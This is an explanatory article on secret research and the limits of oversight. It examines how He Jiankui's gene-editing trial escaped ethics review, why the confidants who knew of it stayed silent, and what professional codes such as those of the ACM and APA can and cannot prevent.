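# Oversight and disclosure of sensitive research conducted in secret

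## What is secret research, and which safeguards are meant to catch it?

Research is secret when someone deliberately hides its existence, purpose or methods from people who would normally review it or hear about it. Examples include weapons work in a secured laboratory, a drug company's unpublished formula, a doctor trying a procedure on patients without asking the hospital's ethics committee, and an artificial intelligence (AI) company using a new model internally before outsiders know about it. Much of this is lawful, but it is still a problem for oversight because most safeguards for safe and honest research depend on someone other than the researchers knowing about the work.

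Scientists have often described science as open. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton listed the free communication of discoveries among the norms of science and called secrecy its antithesis. Historians have since partly revised that picture. *States of Secrecy* (Vermeir and Margócsy, 2012) describes craft guilds that guarded their methods, empires that controlled maps and trade routes, and a Cold War weapons science with its own classified journals and peer review. American physicists working in secret and those working openly sometimes duplicated each other's discoveries.

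In *Deep Secrecy*, a study of government secrecy, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) starts from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's definition of a secret as information that one party intentionally conceals from another. A secret is shallow if the other party knows that something is missing but not what it is, and deep if they have no idea that there is anything to ask about. Pozen treats depth as a continuum that depends on how many people know the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Deep secrets are harder to challenge because people can't decide to investigate, complain or sue over something they don't know is being concealed.

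Outsiders can also come to suspect that a secret exists without anyone revealing its content. In 1940 British and American physicists voluntarily stopped publishing on nuclear fission because they saw what it might lead to. Vermeir and Margócsy recount that the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed the silence and inferred from it that a bomb might be possible.

Research is secret only if someone intends to conceal it. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, an article on research that members of the public run themselves, notes that some of these projects go without ethics review out of innocent ignorance. That omission may be dangerous, but it doesn't make the research secret, because nobody is trying to hide it.

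### Four kinds of concealment

It helps to sort secret research by who is in the dark.

A review board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Researchers can conceal a study from the board by never applying, or they can apply and leave out the part that would cause trouble. In the second case, the board knows of the study and may well approve it, but what it most needed to know remains a deep secret.

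Research can be kept secret from colleagues or an employer. *“Open science” meets commercial realities*, an interview study of synthetic biologists in Australia, describes a mild case. Staff in university commercialisation offices there worry that scientists will give away something patentable, and some scientists bypass the office and judge for themselves what to make public. Secrecy was much stricter in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its director, General Leslie Groves, divided the work into compartments and forbade open discussion of findings between research groups, so most contributors worked in isolation from one another.

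The most ordinary kind of secret research is research kept from the public. Companies guard their processes and professors withhold results until a paper is ready, usually without breaking any rule.

A private laboratory or clinic may keep its work from regulators. This is unlawful only if the law requires disclosure, which it often does not. The state can also keep research secret, and one part of government may hide the work from another. Pozen cites the administration of George W. Bush, which consistently withheld information from members of Congress and investigative bodies.

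The kinds of secret research overlap. The Manhattan Project hid its work from the public and most of its own staff on government orders. A drug company may hide a formula from its rivals but disclose it in full to the regulator. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had helped to create gene-edited babies, had hidden his work from several of these groups at once. These kinds also don't correspond closely to legal categories. Secrecy can be lawful even when it leaves a dangerous project with no outside check, and unlawful even when the project is harmless.

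### Why researchers keep secrets

In *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research*, Resnik (2005) calls openness one of the most important principles of inquiry but lists good reasons to depart from it: protecting priority, credit, intellectual property, the privacy of research participants, and national or international security.

Scientists commonly worry about losing priority, which means being first. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* reports a survey of academic scientists in which 68 percent called themselves very willing to share with other academics. Yet 51 percent agreed, completely or somewhat, that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority, and about 30 percent had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in the previous three years. Secrecy seems to have grown. Half of scientists felt safe discussing their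 ongoing work with others in 1966, but only 26 percent did in 1998, according to survey figures that Vermeir and Margócsy cite.

Trade secret law gives companies a similar motive, because it protects valuable information only as long as its owner keeps it secret. Normally the protection ends when a competitor invents the same thing or takes the product apart to see how it works. Dreyfuss (2024) argues in *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets* that some information never comes out in these ways even though the public needs it, such as the know-how for making crucial medical supplies and the algorithms and training data behind automated decisions. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* examines how hard it is to judge whether a secret deserves protection without first seeing it.

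Some researchers keep their work secret because they think the knowledge itself is dangerous. But in most fields, and in many countries, research is presumed to be open. The US government concluded in 1985 that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes the two main tools for restricting research in exceptional cases, security classification and export control. The Dutch government tried using export control on experiments that altered influenza viruses, and critics have said both tools are poorly suited to biology.

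The remaining reason for secrecy is fear of refusal. A researcher may expect the board to say no, the employer to stop the project or the public to object. This motive is difficult to count because researchers who have it may not admit it. Pozen reports Scheppele's view that people who hide even the fact that they are hiding something are more likely to be embarrassed by what they are hiding, or to care little for the person they are deceiving, but he gives a surprise birthday party as a counterexample.

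### The safeguards and what sets them off

Each safeguard against bad research is triggered by a particular event. A review board, for example, needs an application before it can begin a review.

**Professional codes** are statements of duties that a profession or society adopts and that its members or their employers may enforce. They take effect when someone complains or when a researcher chooses to comply. Codes do not condemn secrecy outright. The Bonn PRINTEGER Statement, a guidance text for research organisations published as *Working with Research Integrity*, asks for an explicit justification whenever publicly funded work is confidential, but accepts that some justifications are legitimate. *Value pluralism in research integrity* compares national codes and finds conflicting duties. The Australian code calls for researchers to share their methods and findings openly. Brazilian directives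 bind team members to confidentiality until the final results are out, unless everyone agrees otherwise, so a researcher who says nothing may be complying with the code.

In the United States, narrower federal rules on research misconduct back up the codes. A revised version has applied to all institutions with Public Health Service funding since January 1, 2026. It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *ORI Issues New Confidentiality Guidance Under The Revised Research Misconduct Regulations* (2026). That definition does not cover an experiment that a scientist records honestly but tells nobody about.

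**Review boards** act on an application from the researcher. In the United States, their legal basis came from a scandal. From 1932, the Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in African American men in a study at Tuskegee, and its doctors did not offer the men penicillin until after a press report in 1972. In 1974, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions to set up boards if they wanted health department money for research on people.

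**Funding conditions** apply when a researcher seeks or accepts a grant. The newest large example is a US policy dated July 20, 2026, which bars federal money from "dangerous gain-of-function research" (roughly, experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful or harder to counter). The penalties include loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Institutions that take federal life-science money must also monitor certain research that other sources pay for, but a laboratory that takes no federal money has not agreed to these conditions. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out that the policy makes the scientist who leads the project responsible, and that it mostly excludes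 purely computational work.

**Licences and inspections** begin with a regulated product, material or site. For example, a company that wants to test an unapproved drug on volunteers must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Inspectors visit places they already know about, either on a routine schedule or because someone has given them cause. Routine visits to review boards are rare. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found about 2,300 boards in the country. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine ones. Together that comes to about one board in seventeen each year.

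**Publication and registries** depend on researchers submitting information. Most journals ask researchers who study people to describe the ethical oversight or explain why there was none. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public database of studies, listed more than 21,000 that were recruiting in the United States in October 2022, but only certain studies have to submit information. Agencies can also change which studies their rules cover by changing definitions. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH updates 'clinical trial' definition* (2026) reports that since May 25, 2026, the National Institutes of Health has stopped treating new proposals for basic experimental studies in humans as clinical trials, so clinical trial requirements no longer apply to them, though other research rules do. Even published work can reveal little. Some of the Australian synthetic biologists appeared to share their work,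 and met the journals' requirements, while disclosing little of it.

**Whistleblowing** starts when an insider reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. It is unusual among safeguards because the project leader does not control whether it starts. But the insider must know enough to see that something is wrong, and fewer people do when a project is compartmentalized, as the Manhattan Project was. The insider must also accept the risk of retaliation. Lawmakers try to lower that risk by making some reports protected disclosures, which means an employer may not punish the person who made them.

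| Safeguard | Trigger | If the trigger never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Professional code | A complaint, or the researcher's own decision to comply | The code remains advice |
| Review board | The researcher's application | The board does not know the study exists |
| Funding condition | A request for a grant, or its award | The funder has no hold over the work |
| Licence and inspection | A permit application, a regulated material or site, or a tip | The regulator has no file and nowhere to visit |
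| Publication and registry | A manuscript or a registration | There is no public record |
| Whistleblowing | An insider who knows enough and decides to report | Outsiders must find out by other means, or by luck |

### Which research the US federal rules reach

American law does not require ethics review for every experiment on a human being. Two sets of federal rules impose most of the requirements that do exist. Both protect only human subjects, so they do not cover research on viruses or software that involves none.

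The Common Rule, so called because many federal agencies share it, applies to research on people that a participating agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). An institution that wants federal support must give a written assurance that it will comply, and before a study begins, the institution must certify that a board has approved it. The rule's definitions exclude some activities, including authorised operations in support of intelligence, defence or other national security missions, and each agency determines for itself which operations those are.

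The FDA's rules on review boards cover research on drugs, medical devices and other products the agency regulates. They appear in *Institutional Review Boards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A study that needs the FDA's permission to begin also needs a board's approval. If a study doesn't need permission but the company plans to use the results in a later application, the FDA may refuse to consider the data if no board oversaw the study. That risk is serious for a company that wants to sell a product, but it matters little to someone who never intends to apply.

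According to *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, a study need not undergo board review if it is conducted outside academia, receives no federal money, and is unconnected to a product that the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency regulates. As an example of this gap, GAO describes a new surgical technique that a private organisation pays to test. GAO also came across a real company whose privately funded trial of invasive surgery fell into the gap, during an undercover test of review boards that Kutz (2009) presented to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Newer technology may widen the gap. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* raises the question of whether a marketing or education study that scans people's brains with a portable machine could escape federal oversight altogether.

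The gap in federal coverage is smaller in practice because most universities apply the federal rules to all studies of people on campus, whoever pays, and state laws still apply where federal rules do not. The gap is widest for private companies, private clinics and individuals working on their own.

Even where the federal rules clearly apply, the researcher or institution has to start the process by writing the application, signing the assurance or asking for the permit. This works reasonably well for people who want approval, money or a product on the market. It is harder to say which safeguards still work when researchers do not cooperate.

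## How did He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment stay hidden, and who knew?

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. In the twenty months since he had applied for ethics approval, about 60 people outside the study had learned or guessed what he was doing. As far as anyone has shown, none of them told an authority that could have stopped him.

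*The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies*, Cohen's 2019 article in *Science*, gives the fullest account. It relies heavily on people who had their own conduct to defend. He Jiankui was not giving interviews by then, and many of his confidants ignored Cohen's requests.

He Jiankui used CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to edit CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. He Jiankui wanted to protect the babies from catching HIV later in life. The husbands in the study had HIV and the wives did not. The babies did not need editing to be safe from their fathers' infections, because drugs kept those infections under control and a routine laboratory step called sperm washing removed the virus before fertilisation. Changes made to an embryo can pass to its descendants, which is one reason many countries forbid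 using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

### From the application to the exposure

He Jiankui trained in the United States, first under Michael Deem at Rice University and then under Stephen Quake at Stanford. In 2012 he moved to the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, where he founded Direct Genomics, a company built on a DNA-sequencing method that Quake had invented. He told many of the scientists he had met through the company about the embryo project, which was not part of the company's business.

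In January 2017, He Jiankui spoke at a small closed meeting in Berkeley on the ethics of gene editing. He described editing CCR5 in mice, monkeys and nonviable human embryos, and said it would be extremely irresponsible to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. Five weeks later, on March 7, he submitted an application with seven signatures to the ethics committee of the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital, seeking approval to create gene-edited people.

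He Jiankui's team held the first consent meeting on Saturday, June 10, 2017, in a SUSTech conference room. He and a postdoctoral researcher spent 50 minutes going through the forms with two couples. Deem and Yu Jun, a well-known Chinese genome scientist, sat in, and a lab member filmed part of the meeting. Both couples agreed to take part, and six more joined later. The forms called the project an "AIDS vaccine development" program, according to Marchione, the Associated Press reporter to whom He had given exclusive interviews. A month after the meeting, He Jiankui gave a talk on his CCR5 work at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. He urged everyone to go slowly because one failure might kill the whole field, but did not mention that his own trial was under way.

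According to He, his team edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 of them in six attempts before one woman became pregnant with twins. He emailed the news to several confidants in early April 2018. The twins were born in October, apparently quite premature, and spent several weeks in hospital. The tests He showed to Marchione suggested that one twin had both copies of the gene altered and the other had only one, and a single altered copy would not prevent infection. Outside scientists who saw the material thought it was not enough to show that the editing had worked or to rule out harm.

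He Jiankui always meant to go public. He and Ryan Ferrell, an American publicist, planned to release a journal paper and an exclusive news story a month or two after an international genome-editing summit in Hong Kong in November 2018. But on November 8, without telling Ferrell, He posted a description of the trial on an official Chinese registry of clinical trials. The reporter Antonio Regalado found it, and MIT Technology Review published his story, *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018), on November 25. The registry data included genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks, but Regalado could not tell whether any child had been born. The Associated Press then published its own story, which reported the birth of the twins. On November 28, He told the summit that a second woman was pregnant.

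### What the safeguards did

It is still unclear whether the hospital's ethics committee ever considered the application. Lin Zhitong, the hospital administrator who headed the committee, told Marchione that the panel thought the work ethical. A day after that interview appeared, the hospital's owner told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it suspected the signatures were forged and would bring in the police, BloombergQuint reported. The company also said the committee had held no relevant meeting. Official investigators later concluded that the papers were forged, but their published findings do not address Lin's remark.

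Both versions reflect poorly on ethics review. If the signatures were forged, the board had no chance to object. If they were real, a committee approved the first attempt to make gene-edited babies, and its chairman had once been a director of the applicant's company. The applicant also promised resistance to cholera, but the studies suggesting that the natural CCR5 mutation protects against smallpox and plague do not mention cholera.

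HarMoniCare was also not the only hospital whose approval mattered. Marchione reported that it was not among the four that, by He's account, provided embryos or the pregnancy attempts. He Jiankui gave Quake a different number, telling him in October 2018, after the twins were born, that two hospitals had taken part and only one had given approval. He soon wrote again to say that the hospital that ran the trial had now signed to acknowledge the other hospital's letter.

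Some hospital staff did not know what the research was. He Jiankui and Deem said they had withheld this to keep the participants' HIV infections from being disclosed. Protecting a patient's diagnosis is a good reason for confidentiality, but it does not explain why people helping with a pregnancy should not know that the embryo had been edited. He Jiankui said that anyone who handled samples that might contain HIV knew of that possibility. The investigators said he had replaced the volunteers' blood test results with those of healthy people.

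SUSTech said that it had been unaware of the project and that He had been on unpaid leave since February 2018, according to the Oman Observer's *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims*. But the consent meeting had taken place on university premises eight months before his leave began, and he kept a laboratory there throughout the leave. This doesn't prove that SUSTech was lying, because its administration may well not have known about a Saturday meeting in a conference room. In SUSTech's *Joint Statement of All Faculty Members of the Department of Biology* (2018), his colleagues condemned the work and said that their department had always paid careful attention to research codes.

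The project may not have had an outside funder who might have asked questions. The registry entry listed a Shenzhen city science fund as a backer, but the fund denied any part in the project, and the investigators concluded that He had paid for it himself.

Chinese rules prohibited He Jiankui's experiment, though less clearly than later condemnations implied. Ministerial guidance from 2003 prohibited fertility clinics from using genetically engineered embryos to establish a pregnancy, but MIT Technology Review noted that it might not have the force of law. China had outlawed human cloning but had no equivalent law on gene editing. Even if binding, the guidance could work only if someone at the clinic recognised the forbidden procedure.

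The trial registry was the only safeguard that exposed anything, and it did so because He Jiankui chose to register the trial more than a year and a half after he began. He wanted recognition, so he was going to make the work public eventually. A researcher content to stay unknown would have had no reason to register.

### The people he told

Ferrell catalogued about 60 people who were not part of the study but knew or suspected what it was before the news broke. He called them the circle of trust. The number is rough because one man compiled it and it mixes firm knowledge with suspicion. The circle included business executives, leading scientists in China and the United States, an American fertility specialist who discussed opening a clinic with He, and at least one Chinese politician. It also included people who helped write a 2017 US National Academies report on genome editing, which some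 critics think encouraged He Jiankui.

Quake knew the longest, and his case is the best documented because he showed his emails to a newspaper. The New York Times' *Gene-Edited Babies* reports that He Jiankui told Quake in August 2016 that he wanted to be the first to create gene-edited babies. Quake says he called it a terrible idea. When he saw that he could not dissuade his former student, he advised him to do it properly, with ethics approval, informed consent and a serious medical need. He Jiankui replied that he would get local approval and asked Quake to keep the plan confidential. When He emailed Quake about the pregnancy in April 2018, Quake answered, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" In his later emails, Quake offered advice and polite encouragement but did not tell He to stop.

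Quake forwarded the pregnancy email to a senior gene-editing expert, who replied that he had assumed this had already happened. After the births, Quake texted another scientist, whom he described as extremely prominent in the field. That scientist suggested that He Jiankui present the work in Hong Kong. Neither seems to have proposed telling a regulator, the hospital or SUSTech. Quake withheld the first expert's name, and the newspaper did not identify the second.

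Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts and a scientific adviser to Direct Genomics, objected more plainly. Choi and Marchione (2019), in *US Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies, emails show*, published emails in which Mello told He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health. Mello added that he did not want anyone to think he approved, and wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello remained an adviser for eight more months, attended a company meeting in China about a week before the summit, and resigned on December 6, after the scandal broke. In a statement, Mello said that their earlier conversations had been hypothetical and that he had not known He Jiankui was personally interested in human gene editing. That may explain Mello's conduct in 2017, but he knew of the pregnancy by April 2018.

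Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who works on gene editing, heard of the plan in January 2018. He Jiankui told him that an ethics panel had approved it. Porteus was angry and spent at least half an hour explaining that the plan was wrong because it had no medical justification and He Jiankui had not discussed it publicly. He Jiankui sat silent and red-faced, and Porteus assumed he had talked him out of it. In fact, He Jiankui's team had already tried once to transfer an edited embryo and failed.

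William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford, met He Jiankui several times and tried to slow him down, hoping that a personal relationship would keep him from doing something foolish. Accounts differ on how much Hurlbut knew. Cohen writes that Hurlbut knew He Jiankui wanted to do the experiment, while Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement* reports Hurlbut as saying that He Jiankui never told him of any intention to create pregnancies. Hurlbut has said consistently that he did not know anyone had implanted an edited embryo.

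Bill Efcavitch, an American biotechnology executive on the Direct Genomics advisory board, was another early confidant. He doubted that any pregnancy would be viable and asked He why he would risk his career. When Efcavitch learned of the pregnancy, he secretly hoped it would fail. Steve Lombardi, a consultant whom Quake had introduced to He, was more welcoming. In August 2017, He asked Lombardi to find investors for a new company in "genetic medical tourism", based in China or perhaps Thailand. Lombardi thought the technology too crude to edit embryos safely and told He to deal with the ethics, but he sounded out several investors anyway. He withdrew from the planned meeting the following January.

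It is harder to tell how much the two observers at the consent meeting knew. Yu Jun says that he did not know He planned to implant edited embryos, and that he and Deem were chatting about something else. Deem was probably more than a confidant. Deem told Marchione that he had been present when potential participants gave consent and that he was sure they understood the risks. STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In ‘CRISPR Babies’ Project* (2019) revealed that Deem was the senior author on a paper about the work that was sent to *Nature* but that no journal published. According to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, STAT reported in 2022 that Deem had regularly received data on the research subjects during the trial. Deem's lawyers deny this and have also said that he did not meet the parents of the edited children.

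### Why nobody reported it

Most of these people disapproved of the experiment, and the simplest explanation for their silence is that they did not know whom to tell. Greely, a Stanford law professor, writes in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019) that Porteus considered telling someone about He's likely plans but did not know where to go. If both men had worked at the same university, Porteus could have gone to a dean or a department chair, but it was much less obvious how a Stanford professor should report a researcher at SUSTech. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped lead the Hong Kong summit, also told the Associated Press that it was not clear how anyone would have raised concerns.

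This excuse is more convincing for some confidants than for others. Quake found two senior people to tell, and Mello could have asked the company's other advisers or his own university what to do. No one seems to have written to SUSTech's president, though a letter might have achieved nothing.

The claimed ethics approval probably mattered more in Quake's case. In 2016 Quake had assumed that a committee would either supervise He or turn him down, and that a refusal would stop him. When He sent him the approval document in June 2017, Quake concluded that the hospital was now responsible for managing the project. Quake told The New York Times that he would have been very aggressive about telling people if he had seen any hint of misconduct. The document, which may have been forged, therefore reassured an outsider who had doubts, as well as helping to recruit patients. Quake could have written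 to the hospital to check, but people rarely verify a colleague's ethics approval, and until then he had no particular reason to suspect a fake, only a feeling that He was the sort to cut corners.

Loyalty and habits of confidentiality also helped keep the experiment secret. He Jiankui was a former student of some of the confidants and a business associate of others, and he repeatedly asked them to keep his news private. Greely points out that scientists depend on such confidences. They discuss unpublished work because they trust colleagues not to pass it on to rivals, and peer review usually has strict confidentiality rules. Informers can lose friends and collaborators, and may face a libel suit, especially if they compete with the person they report.

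Charo and Greely disagree about how much to blame the scientists who knew. The New York Times reports Charo's view that they were not necessarily complicit if they told He to follow ethical and research standards and hoped that institutions would step in. Greely thinks they should have spoken up. He is largely convinced that science should create a duty to report, but admits that he does not know how to draft one. The rule would have to specify whether it covers unethical but lawful work, how much evidence a scientist needs before reporting, and who would screen complaints from jealous rivals. The presidents of three national academies had already called for an international mechanism to let scientists raise such concerns.

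Greely seems to have the better of this argument, because the advice Charo defends worked only if an institution was watching. The timing also supports him. The embryo transfer that led to the twins took place in late March 2018, so Quake had more than a year and a half to give a warning that might have prevented it, and Porteus had about two months. The second mother was still pregnant in late January 2019, so her embryo transfer must have come after He emailed his confidants about the first pregnancy in April 2018. A prompt and successful report that month might have prevented the third birth.

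### Did He deceive everyone?

The National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* summarises the preliminary findings that investigators from Guangdong province announced on January 21, 2019. They said that He Jiankui had organised and financed the experiment himself in pursuit of fame, forged ethics papers with the help of others, and deliberately evaded supervision. They reported that eight couples took part, of whom one dropped out and five did not conceive. State media reported that He Jiankui had acted alone, although the same investigation described a team that included foreigners.

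The inquiry published no evidence or documents, did not name its investigators, and included no outsiders. SUSTech had said it wanted international experts to form an independent committee and publish the results, but Cohen found that no such inquiry had taken place.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not one of the confidants, doubts the official story. He told Cohen that He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a ‘rogue’". Church also thinks the Chinese government must have known at every step, because its surveillance is so good and He Jiankui was not especially secretive. His first point is well supported, but the second is a guess, since a state that can watch its scientists closely may still miss a trial at one fertility clinic. Church has many collaborators in China and defended some aspects of the experiment, so he is not neutral, but he may still be right.

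Some evidence suggests that officials knew. In a text message that Cohen obtained, He said he had discussed when to announce the birth with "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to him identified as a deputy mayor and science director of the Shenzhen district of Nanshan. Xie did not reply to Cohen's questions. The New Yorker later described how Chinese officials had at first supported He, according to *Another profile of the CRISPR-babies guy*, a review of the article by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group. But Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, said in remarks republished by the Genetic Literacy Project that research on human embryos is legal in China, so the government or the university might have paid for it without knowing that He would start a pregnancy.

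Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, objects to the lone-deceiver account for another reason. He thinks it suits scientific leaders, who can say they failed to spot one rogue without examining their own part. Greely, in *The Ethics And Potential Of Editing Humans*, an extract from his 2021 book, still called much of the story unconfirmed and dubious.

The two accounts can both be true. He could have forged the approval and misled hospital staff while speaking fairly freely to people he admired or whose advice, contacts or good opinion he wanted. This seems the most likely version on the available evidence, and it would mean he hid the trial most carefully from people who could have refused him permission.

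### Punishment, inquiries and new rules

SUSTech dismissed He on the day the Guangdong findings came out. On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). Two colleagues from medical institutes in Guangdong received lesser sentences. Zhang Renli was sentenced to two years in prison, and Qin Jinzhou, the embryologist who had injected the editing tool in some of the attempts, received a suspended term of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty. Xinhua said that prosecutors had presented substantial evidence of the forgery, but the court closed the trial to the public, so outsiders could not examine that evidence. The verdict also confirmed the birth of a third edited child.

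*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* explains that the charge rested on none of the three having a doctor's licence. That left it unclear what the court could have done with a licensed doctor. A 2021 amendment to China's criminal law made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a crime in itself, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

China also changed its rules on ethics review. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that leading Chinese ethicists called in *Nature* in May 2019 for reforms including better regulation, registration and monitoring. A later national guideline calls for universities and medical and research institutions to set up ethics committees if they do life-science or medical research involving humans. In the South China Morning Post's *Ban He Jiankui, creator of gene-edited babies,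 from experimenting on people*, one Chinese bioethicist welcomed the guideline but said it did not cover everything, and raised the case of private companies.

In the United States, universities did most of the known follow-up. SUSTech's president had written to Stanford alleging that Quake gave instructions for the experiment and its publicity, which Quake denied. A Stanford faculty member and an outside investigator reviewed the dealings that Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut had with He. The university said in its *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* that its researchers had taken no part in the work, had expressed serious concerns and, when He went ahead anyway, had urged him to follow proper scientific practices. Stanford released no details beyond that summary, which did not address whether any of the researchers should have alerted someone.

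Rice said in November 2018 that it had not known about the work, and it opened a full investigation of Deem. More than a year later, The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020) reported that the university had given no further public updates. The federal Office for Human Research Protections had also begun investigating Deem around January 2019. Deem left Rice in the summer of 2020, and the university has still not made its findings public.

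By June 2023, He was out of prison and using CRISPR again in a new laboratory he had set up. He told an interviewer that the three children were living normal, peaceful lives, but would not say where they were or whether the editing had harmed them (Michigan Public, 2023). He said that the world should eventually know, but that it was too early to tell it.

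## What can professional codes prevent?

A professional code could still affect researchers who work in secret. They may feel bound by it even when nobody is watching. Colleagues who learn of the work can cite the code when they object to it or report it. If the work comes to light, a professional society, employer or funder can use the code to justify punishing them, which may deter others.

### Does reading a code change what people decide?

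The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, says its code of ethics is meant to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

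Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told 78 of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each of 11 dilemmas, participants then chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. Seven of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted online about matters such as user data, honesty to customers and the responsibility to report. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

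Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written the test-cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The comparison group had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general appeal. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, and the participants only reported what they would do. Spending a few minutes with a code also differs from spending years in a profession that takes one seriously. On the other hand, nobody in the study stood to lose a discovery or a job by giving the ethical answer, as a researcher with a secret project might.

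Earlier results were mixed. McNamara and colleagues adapted a 1998 experiment on business students that had also found no effect, but they cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code. Their own experiment seems to have no published replication. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it, with several other studies, as evidence that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. Vagueness may be part of the reason. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites research showing that codes like the ACM's often lack guidance developers can act on.

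Nineteen students mentioned afterwards that they recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to write it. A familiar case with known consequences may influence people more than a list of principles does, although people who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

### Codes that leave room

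Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers but, as McNamara and colleagues note, did not take them to the authorities. An employee in that position needs a rule clear enough to cite against the boss. A professional code may not contain such a rule if the people who want the work done influence its drafting.

The American Psychological Association (APA) is the best-documented example. In November 2014, weeks before a Senate committee published its report on torture by the CIA, the APA's board asked David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate whether the association had colluded with the government over interrogations. According to The Conversation's *How the largest association of psychologists in the US colluded in torture*, his inquiry covered ethical guidelines issued in 2002 and 2005, which set out when psychologists could take part in interrogations.

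Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, concluded that APA officials, principally the ethics director, had aligned the association's ethics guidelines with what the Defense Department wanted. They described "loose, high-level ethical guidelines" (quoted in Psychiatric News) that constrained the department no more than its existing interrogation rules did. The guidelines declared it ethical for psychologists to help interrogate detainees but did not strictly limit psychologists' role in intentionally inflicting pain.

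An older provision made this worse by letting psychologists defer to governing authority when the law conflicted with the code. The APA had meant it for matters such as confidentiality and child custody, but once the Bush administration's lawyers had approved "enhanced interrogation", a psychologist could cite it to justify taking part. In 2007 the APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, told Psychiatric News that torture was not interrogation, and that interrogation done competently and ethically was an inherently psychological practice. Behnke and others named in the report rejected its conclusions and sued for defamation.

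Hoffman's team also concluded that the APA had improperly handled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists, according to *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'* (Sutton, 2015). Complaints might otherwise have made up for the weak guidelines. If the team's findings are right, a psychologist who objected to a colleague's secret work could expect little help from either the guidelines or the complaints process, and the colleague could truthfully claim the profession's approval.

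### Did the 2017 report on embryo editing give He Jiankui a licence?

Critics complain that the US National Academies' 2017 report on human genome editing was permissive enough for He Jiankui to use as justification. Nobody accuses the Academies, which advise the government on science, of colluding with him. The report was advice rather than a code, but scientists treated it as a leading statement of what their profession would accept.

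The National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017) summarised a report which concluded that trials of heritable editing could be permitted in the future, but only for serious conditions and under strict oversight. Among other things, the report required that there be no reasonable alternative, that researchers edit only genes convincingly shown to cause the disease, and that credible animal studies come first. It acknowledged that these criteria were "necessarily vague" because different societies would interpret them differently. In *Human Germline Genome Editing*, the bioethicist Baylis (2017) asked how the academies had moved such editing from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in 14 months.

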